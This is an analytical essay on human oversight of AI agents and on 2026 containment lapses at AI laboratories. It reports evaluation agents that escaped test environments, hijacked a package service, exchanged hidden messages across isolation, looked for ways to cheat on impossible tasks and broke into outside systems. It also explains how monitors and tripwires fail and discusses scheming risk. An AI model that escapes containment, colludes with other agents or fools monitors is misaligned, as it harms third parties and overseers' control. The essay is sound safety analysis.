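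This fieldwork shows what hidden errors look like and why people miss them, but it can't show how often ordinary users miss them, because it was the job of the scientists in the laboratory to examine agents.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They mean partly that attention fades during a long session of approvals, and the evidence for this is fairly good. They also claim that people who leave their work to agents gradually lose the skills they would need to judge it. An operator can recover her attention during a half-hour break, but if this second claim is right, she would also need to keep practising the work herself to maintain those skills.

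The evidence for this second claim is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills in other kinds of automated work, developers' own accounts, and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. A direct test would compare how many planted errors people catch at the start and end of a year of supervising agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programming skill was linked to success, which suggests that losing skill would matter, but not that supervising agents causes the loss.

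Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed it. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. Tired reviewers tend to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training could reward the agent for producing more of them, even if nobody intends this. That would make the next reviewer's job even harder.

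Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a list for people to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. That first difference is real, but the shift from approving actions to interrupting them suggests that people are adapting, at least somewhat.

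Several of their proposals fit the experiments well. They suggest that an agent finish a sensible unit of work and present all its changes together, which would make review more like reading a plan than answering a stream of prompts. They suggest rotating reviewers and planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. They also want approvals to come from someone who doesn't benefit from them. On the test machine, the engineer with results due at noon would no longer decide whether her own agent may keep its connection.

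These measures have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff may learn only to look careful. People may also dislike tools that force them to think. Passi is an author of the interviews, the fieldwork and the position paper, so the agreement among them is weaker support than if three separate teams had produced them.

### What employers allow and what European law requires

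Many organisations are giving AI agents more freedom. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84 per cent said they could see how AI accesses their data and systems, only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

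Help Net Security does not say who paid for the survey, but the only expert it quotes is a vice-president of Illumio, a company that sells products for limiting what systems can reach. The survey is therefore best treated as industry-sponsored, and its figures as respondents' accounts of their own organisations rather than measurements. The vice-president says that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better but rarely restrict it, which fits the research on procrastination.

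Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

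Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it doesn't directly conflict with Anthropic's argument that such a requirement would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. It mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, and sets no minimum share of dangerous actions that they must catch. A provider could supply clear instructions, a stop button and a warning about automation bias while its customers' staff approve nearly everything. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely address whether people can realistically do what is required of them. The warning about automation bias is probably the weakest part, because reminders do little to help people find rare targets.

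The requirement does not apply yet, because an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can run commands. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would not normally apply to a laboratory that tests its own agent on an offline machine.

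## Lapses in containment at AI laboratories in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI models had reached the internet from test environments that staff believed were closed, and had then broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies were running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computers, and had deliberately left out many of the safeguards used in their released products. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it makes containment depend much more on the test environment.

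### A connection that two companies thought was closed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target on a private network. The instructions incorrectly stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew the connection was open.

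Anthropic lists several checks that could have revealed the problem: testing every path to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs during the runs, or reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Both companies could have done some of this, but each apparently took the state of the connection for granted.

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one on 21 July. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, found signs of internet access, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified six runs in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

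The harm was limited. One organisation lost control of login credentials and several hundred rows of data, and malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems.

Checking the connection by hand before each of the 141,006 runs would have taken 11,750 hours at five minutes per check, or about six years of one person's working time. But a single evaluation can consist of thousands of runs, so a person could check the environment once and have a program repeat the check. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation begins. It also wants them to tell models "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

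### What the first search missed

To disclose any incidents quickly, Anthropic had AI agents search the transcripts, but the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and discovered a fourth break-in, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

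Equifax made a similar mistake when its scan missed the vulnerable website. A search can't rule out problems in places it doesn't cover, and Anthropic had to widen its search more than 3,000-fold before it could say with much confidence that there were no other serious cases.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models had written that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it wrote that the models had leaned towards this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' statements. Under both explanations, leaving the connection open was a human lapse. But a team that accepted the July explanation might have closed the connection and considered the matter settled.

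In early April, Anthropic's security team had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from these evaluations, after the fact. The open connection remained because nobody had directed the security effort at evaluations.

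### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's test environment had no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software through an internal package service, which fetched it from outside. Staff had tested and validated this arrangement, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

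The flaws were unknown, but staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The table follows the sequence in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the package service. An internal team sees forbidden internet access and messages between agents | The leaders of the July response do not learn how significant this is |
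| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After the package service fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and blocks the routes it knows about |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody notices |
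| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 17 July | OpenAI learns that Hugging Face has announced a break-in | It asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads to an investigation | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and stops the evaluation |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's own agents were attacking other companies. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, as The Decoder reported.

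The decision of 27 June may have looked sensible at the time, though it is now the easiest to criticise. The evaluation tested hacking ability, so an alarm about hacking had an obvious innocent explanation, as many of the alarms that security analysts see do. This is a guess about how the responders at OpenAI reasoned.

The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff repaired the fault they had found, but the people in charge did not understand that agents had been passing messages to one another for weeks, or what that implied. The team that had seen this in May had information that would probably have changed the decision. The rebuild also wiped the messages, so the service looked clean when the tests resumed. As far as the responders knew, nobody outside had come to harm, and people often learn too little from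 such near misses. OpenAI later investigated and found that agents had written files to an outside platform as early as 26 May.

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day and accepted slightly more blame in the shorter one. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

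The timeline published a month after the disclosure shows that OpenAI staff reconsidered the danger in late June and again in early July, and let the evaluations continue both times. Before the timeline came out, and within days of the disclosure, Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test and should have reassessed whenever the agents gained new capabilities (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

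METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an outside check on part of this. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Reading those messages at ten seconds each would take a person 194 hours. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

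METR's investigation covered the agents, not the events in May or OpenAI's own response, so OpenAI's account is the only evidence of what staff knew and decided. That account is more believable because it includes facts that embarrass the company. OpenAI could require METR to leave out non-public information, but METR reports that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

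### An unchecked setting and an unknown flaw

The incidents at Anthropic are direct evidence that people neglect checks, because anyone who had tried to open a web page from inside the test environment would have discovered that it was online. A test like this would not have revealed the flaws in OpenAI's package service, so an operator who completed every item on a checklist would still have wrongly certified that the environment was closed.

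Relying on one barrier as though it could not fail is a misjudgement, even when nobody knows of a flaw in it. OpenAI could not have known about these particular flaws, but it could have expected some, given the record of isolation software that Babcock and colleagues had described. It now recommends several independent controls for each security objective and advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust. Anthropic likewise admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

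The OpenAI case also includes some ordinary lapses. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in an operating system to get further into OpenAI's research systems. The flaw played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and it was recent, so OpenAI may have been only slightly late in patching it. A larger lapse was that OpenAI ran these evaluations without switching on its existing monitoring programs, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flag signs of misconduct. Anthropic had a similar gap in its monitoring, and both companies had put more effort into monitoring their staff's everyday use of coding agents than into monitoring tests of hacking ability.

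A simple review of the tasks might also have helped. In the evaluation that led to the attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, though an unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. Nobody had intended to set impossible tasks. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm beforehand that each exercise has a solution.

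On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. No barrier had failed, because people had decided that internet access was acceptable and the testers had deliberately given it to the model.

In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, two heads of security companies said the laboratories had made avoidable mistakes, which one called "preventable security mistakes". That description fits the open connection at Anthropic better than the unknown flaws at OpenAI. Both spoke before OpenAI published its timeline, which contains better evidence of human error in that case. The article also mentions a growing market of start-ups selling protection for test environments, so some people in the industry stand to gain from this diagnosis.

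### Why these cases give no failure rate

A model broke into somebody's system in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and the first count had missed a case. This is not the rate at which containment failed, because the lapse was the open connection, and a connection can be open in thousands of runs without anything happening. The total also covers runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access, including many in which it may have had no opportunity to do so. Calculating how often the safeguard failed would require knowing in how many runs the connection should have been closed, and in how many of those it was open.

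The incidents also do not show how often released models would do the same. OpenAI found in later experiments that its standard instructions and software for customers can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this evaluation. Anthropic calculates that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three break-ins it announced in July. Both companies were assessing their own products, but a model plausibly behaves worse with its protections switched off.

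Published incidents also come only from organisations that searched their records and chose to report what they found. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, wrote after the July announcements that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. More cases have emerged since, and by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of this increase must reflect a more thorough search, so it can't show whether containment was getting worse.

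### Pauses and a new rule for alarms

Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July, shut down the research model that had done most of the damage, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations, briefly paused internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this work, with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved 150 engineers to security and related work, but that effort began in April, before anyone knew about the incidents, so it was not a response to them.

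OpenAI's most interesting change is that responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required them to justify continuing. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which could reduce the kind of confusion that preceded the restart on 7 July.

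The rule will be hard to keep if most alerts are false. If 49 out of 50 severe alerts are harmless, responders have to interrupt their colleagues' work 50 times or find reasons not to, and they will always be able to say "it was false last time". Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks and human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

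OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitors after the incident specifically to recognise this sort of behaviour, which makes this attack easier to catch than a new one. Anthropic tested its own new monitors against its incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the case of the malicious software, because the monitor also treated the model's written claims that it was in a simulation as true.

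### September and October

The first test of the new precautions came in September, when a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It had begun tightening its network controls less than two months earlier, and the cause was again a setting rather than an unknown flaw. The incident suggests that greater attention doesn't prevent configuration errors, at least while engineers are rebuilding many systems at once. However, OpenAI discovered this problem much sooner than it had discovered the one in the spring.

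Training resumed on 1 October, this time without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments and a large exercise in which the company's strongest models tried to break out of them. The models found previously unknown flaws, including paths to the internet, and OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws.

One flaw from this exercise, in the widely used data-compression tool Brotli, shows how upkeep can fail without any operator being careless. Developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. Until they did, an administrator who promptly installed every release would still have had the flaw.

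METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has increased. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have office space and access to internal tools, and may publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

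It is too early to say whether these measures will last. The gains from phishing training in the German agency and from electronic badges in hospitals also lasted for months before they began to fade. Almost any precaution should still seem to be working three months after a public embarrassment. Cutting off internet access is more likely to last than the 30-minute rule, because it doesn't require anyone to make a difficult decision at night. But OpenAI's August plan allowed some research workloads to use a controlled internet service case by case, and such exceptions can accumulate.

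### Commercial pressure as a rival explanation

A laboratory may also leave a risk in place because competitors would gain ground while it dealt with the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The company deliberately reconsidered the commitment and announced the change, so the decision is evidence about competition but weak evidence about whether people are careless.

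Commercial pressure leads people to accept a risk they have seen, whereas neglect means they never saw it, so what staff knew helps tell the two explanations apart. The open connection in Irregular's exercises looks like neglect, because closing it would have cost very little and both companies thought it was already closed. The restart at OpenAI on 7 July could be either. Staff resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. They may have been under pressure to keep to a schedule, or they may have believed the repair was enough. Staff messages from 5 to 7 July could settle the question, but the published reports do not.

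Pressure can also cause neglect indirectly, when somebody sets a pace that reviewers can't keep up with. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide about each task that the monitors flagged. Under those conditions, flawed tasks can get through without anyone choosing to overlook them. The flaws mostly let models cheat and had nothing to do with open connections, but a person checking the settings of a test environment could become overloaded in the same way.

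The pauses are some evidence against a purely commercial explanation. OpenAI says that its response has come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but a company whose agents have just attacked another company also has commercial reasons to pause. Anthropic's decision in April to freeze all changes to its training tasks for about a month is better evidence that a laboratory will slow down for safety, because it came before the disclosures and nobody outside the company was demanding it. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them.

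Anthropic distinguishes between slowing down within one company and slowing down across the industry, which it says would require coordination to prevent a race to the bottom. A company could prevent a lapse like the one in Irregular's exercises on its own, by using a program that tests the connection before each run. Such a program would not help when a laboratory knows about a risk but accepts it because a competitor might otherwise get ahead.

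## What human lapses imply for containing advanced AI

People overlook rare problems, put off maintenance and get used to exceptions, and in 2026 two laboratories discovered that their test environments were less closed than staff had believed. Getting from there to a conclusion about more advanced systems takes several further claims:

1. Containment works only if people keep doing certain things, such as checking, patching and deciding which exceptions to allow.
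2. Each of these acts sometimes fails, and fails more often as time passes.
3. Some failures will happen while the container holds an AI system that is able and disposed to use them.
4. Some of the resulting harm cannot be undone.
5. Containment should therefore not rest on operators' care alone.

This conclusion assumes that a laboratory can add a safeguard that won't fail when its operators do. It doesn't predict that containment will fail or imply that care is worthless.

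### Containers that need little upkeep

Containing advanced AI would probably still require people to repeat precautions, even though a computer without network hardware stays offline whatever its operators forget. Babcock and colleagues thought physical isolation insufficient because it does not stop an AI system from tampering with the tests, the monitoring programs or the hardware it runs on. They also expected advanced systems to need many connected computers in a data centre, where network hardware cannot be left out and somebody has to keep the connections separate from the internet.

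*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that containment can also fail without any technical escape, because operators may deliberately grant a system broad access to make it more useful or convenient. Someone has to keep reviewing that access for as long as the system runs.

The objection is right that a laboratory can greatly reduce the number of acts it depends on, and the arithmetic shows how much this helps.

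### Missing one check in a hundred

Suppose an operator checks the connection before each of 200 runs, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of failing because she skips it or looks without noticing a problem. The chance that at least one check fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. This is despite an excellent failure rate per check; the caregivers who skipped hand-washing and the testers who approved a dangerous command failed far more often. If the laboratory redesigned the machine so that it needed only 10 checks, the chance of at least one failure would fall to 10 per cent.

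People don't always get worse with time. Hospital staff with electronic badges cleaned their hands more and more reliably for about twenty months before they became less reliable. But the conclusion barely depends on whether people get worse. The chance of at least one failure over the 200 runs is already 87 per cent if the operator's failure rate stays at 1 per cent, and it would be 98 per cent if the rate rose steadily from 1 to 3 per cent.

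A better objection is that a failed check can lead to a breach only when the connection is open. In the earlier example, the connection was open before 10 of 500 runs, or 2 per cent. If checks fail at random, a failure coincides with an open connection in 1 run out of 5,000, and the chance of this happening at least once in 200 runs is only about 4 per cent. That is reassuring for one machine, but over 10,000 runs the chance is 86 per cent, and Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity evaluations covered 141,006 runs. The estimate is also too low if operators skip checks to save time, since such lapses don't happen at random.

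### Two checks that fail together

The usual remedy is a second check. If each check fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 run out of 10,000, and the chance that this happens at least once in 200 runs is about 2 per cent. The failures are independent only if whatever defeats one check does not make the other more likely to fail.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines it for power plants as multiple component failures "from shared root causes".

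An airliner nearly crashed this way on 5 May 1983. The night before, a mechanic had replaced an oil-system part in each of its three engines without noticing that the new parts lacked their rubber seals. The airline ran each engine for ten seconds to check for leaks, but a leak took at least 30 seconds to show. The plane was flying from Miami to Nassau with 172 people on board when the crew shut down one engine because its oil pressure was low. Then the gauges for all three engines showed no oil. The crew radioed that the gauges were probably wrong, since the chance of all three engines losing their oil was "almost nil". They would have been right if the engines had been independent, but all three were missing the same seals. The other two engines failed, and the crew restarted the first just in time to land.

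Engineers have a simple way to include shared causes in the calculation. In the beta-factor model, which the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes in a handbook for risk analysts, *Q* is the chance that one component fails and *β* is the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. With two checks,

chance that both fail = *βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both checks fail, and the second is the probability that both fail for separate reasons. If *Q* is 1 per cent and a tenth of the failures share a cause, the result is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, almost eleven times the figure for independent checks.

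| Arrangement | Chance that every check fails in one run | Chance of this at least once in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 in 100 | 87% |
| Two independent checks | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| Two checks, a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 925 | 19% |
| Three checks, a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 1,000 | 18% |

The third check is almost useless, because even a hundred checks cannot reduce the first term. Halving the share of common causes would help more, lowering the figure for two checks from 19 to 11 per cent.

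The one-tenth is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *β* for operators at AI laboratories. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause always makes the whole group fail. But two operators could easily share a cause of error, such as an ambiguous status line, a noon deadline or a mistaken belief about the file server. The NRC handbook lists similar design, the same environment and the same maintenance among the causes of components failing together. Buying from different manufacturers removes only some of these causes. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, pumps with two kinds of drive failed because they had the same kind of packing.

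Time can act as a shared cause too. Suppose two operators don't influence each other, but each one's failure rate rises steadily from 1 to 3 per cent over the 200 runs. The chance that both fail on the same run at least once is then about 8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if their failure rates had stayed at 1 per cent. So a gradual decline in care, which made little difference to the single check, quadruples the risk when a laboratory relies on two.

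Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe in the first place. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, all ten would fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai worry, for example, that developers will not accept the cost of safety. Such commercial pressure could weaken the patching, checks and reviews at the same time.

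### Whether more or better people would help

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. He gave three reasons: extra guards can share a weakness with the existing ones, each may do less because others are watching, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman suspects that the more than 100 people who reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft each did less because others were also checking it. The spacecraft crashed that year, apparently because switches were installed upside down.

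Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards are not independent but shows that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on how much each one reduces the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies it by 0.85 or 0.95 for each addition. The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective.

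| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn notes that no public data show which of these is right. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but with a simulation rather than real guards. In every column, a second person helps and a sixth adds little or does harm. A laboratory could also reduce shirking by having two operators each record their results before seeing the other's.

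Better operators might help more than additional ones. Babcock and colleagues hope that screening and training will reduce failures, though they admit that the few people selected could face extremely clever deception. If screening and training cut the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in 200 runs would drop from 87 to 18 per cent, but the trained guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant are a reason to doubt that selection achieves so much. Operators who passed the same tests and took the same course may well have the same blind spots, so selection doesn't make them independent.

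Yudkowsky's gatekeeper role-plays are weak evidence against relying on selected staff, because they were informal and their key transcripts remain unpublished.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations run hazardous systems for decades with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied several of them, including American aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover land jets on a moving deck. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their safety record to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

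Charles Perrow, who disputed Vaughan's account of the Challenger accident, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads faster than people can stop it. Careful staff can make such accidents rarer but cannot prevent them all.

Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses, although the fact that no weapon had ever detonated by accident seems to favour La Porte and Roberts. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for jets with nuclear weapons to take off, and an officer had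 to stop them on the runway. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan concludes that the military had done worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected, and blames "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

Forty-five years without an accidental detonation is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because by the rule of three it rules out only a yearly chance above about 7 per cent. La Porte replied to his critics that his group had never claimed accidents were impossible, and had only tried to explain why these organisations had so few. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, and for containment, the kind of system a laboratory resembles matters more than their remaining disagreement.

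Carrier deck crews repeat nearly the same landing thousands of times and see each result within seconds. A laboratory has a harder time learning from experience because it replaces its models every few months and may not discover a lapse until much later. OpenAI's package service also fits Perrow's first property, since agents reached the internet through a service meant to keep them off it. His second property fits less well because a laboratory can usually halt a test and lose only time and money, whereas a pilot can't stop in mid-air and a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. The laboratory loses this advantage if nobody notices the problem or if the agent has already acted outside the laboratory.

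### Programs that check in place of people

A program does not get bored, and the classifier in Anthropic's approval-prompt study blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. In response to the claim that humans will remain in control, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that human intervention works only if people have enough information, enough time and a workable way to stop the activity. Limited permissions and automatic monitoring can reduce what people have to do, so control doesn't require a person to approve every action.

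But people still configure and maintain the programs, just as automatic certificate renewal still needs an alarm for when it stops. A program's failures also follow a different pattern from a person's. Suppose an operator has to check a machine on each of its 200 runs a year, and misses 1 per cent of the checks at random. A program that replaces her works perfectly in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year someone has misconfigured it and it misses every check. Both miss an average of two checks a year. The operator misses at least one check in 87 per cent of years and the program in only 1 per cent, but the program's bad year leaves the machine unchecked for all 200 runs.

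Concentrated failures are more dangerous if nobody checks for them, but they are much easier to find by testing. Once a week, with no agent on the machine, an operator could deliberately open the connection and see whether the program refuses to start a run. If a properly configured program always refuses, one test would reveal a misconfiguration, whereas testing the operator once would reveal almost nothing about how often she fails.

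Staff can also switch off the programs that monitor an AI system. Tripwires, for example, shut the system down when they detect something abnormal. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable tripwires that seem to give false alarms, "to disastrous effect".

The problem of shared causes also arises when AI is used to check AI. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of the same program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent replication with 48 versions written by five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. The replication also found substantial shared failures. The paper also reports that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model judging others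 favours those similar to itself.

A laboratory that has one model write the container's settings, a second review them and a third test them may have less protection than three independent checks would provide, because the models could all be wrong for the same reason. A short conventional program that tries to open a web page from inside the container checks only whether the web is reachable, but it has so little in common with the models that it is unlikely to share their error.

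### Whether an AI system would use a lapse

The most disputed premise is that some lapses will coincide with an AI system that is able and disposed to use them. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split up a version of this question. By scheming they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They write the risk as a product:

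P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it does)

Containment mainly reduces the last factor. Someone who thinks either of the other two is close to zero can accept all the claims about careless operators and still not worry much about scheming.

The risk from a security lapse depends heavily on how likely an AI system is to exploit it. In a hypothetical laboratory that does 10,000 runs a year, an open connection gets past the checks in two of them. One researcher thinks that an AI system would use such an opening to do irreversible harm 1 time in 1,000, while another thinks 1 time in a million. The first should put the yearly risk at about 1 in 500 and the second at about 1 in 500,000. Halving the operators' failure rate would halve both estimates, but they would still differ by a factor of 1,000.

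Ordinary testing may not settle the disagreement. Balesni and colleagues describe a system that acts on only 1 in 10,000 good opportunities it sees. A laboratory that staged 1,000 convincing opportunities would have a 10 per cent chance of catching it, but over 100,000 real ones the system would almost certainly act at least once. They conclude that the science is too young for a laboratory to base its case for safety mainly on the claim that its systems wouldn't scheme.

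A sceptic can fairly object that this system is hypothetical, and that if no observation counts against hidden goals, the worry about them can justify any precaution. But the premise doesn't require scheming. In the 2026 incidents, agents used openings to break into other organisations' systems while attempting the tasks they had been given. We can say they were able, and in some sense disposed, to use a lapse without assuming they had a long-term plan. Those models lacked many of the safeguards of released products, and the harm they did was limited. The incidents therefore support the weak form of the premise, that some systems will use a lapse, but leave open whether more advanced systems would look for lapses or wait for them.

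Those possibilities differ in how much an operator's mistakes matter. Most lapses will pass without harm, as they have so far, if a system uses an opening only when its task happens to lead there, but the first lapse is enough to cause harm if the system tries the connection on every run.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Most of the damage in the 2026 incidents was probably repairable, since organisations can change stolen passwords and rebuild computers. A laboratory can let operators make mistakes and improve the safeguards after each one only if the resulting harm can be repaired.

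Some harm is irreversible even on a small scale. Nobody can take back confidential data once others have copied it. Balesni and colleagues point out that someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run the model without any of its safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki note that stopping an activity may prevent further damage without reversing what has already spread.

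Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a disaster can be enormous and still leave people able to recover, and that each step from a local failure to a permanent loss for humanity needs its own evidence. The lapses described so far are evidence only for the early steps.

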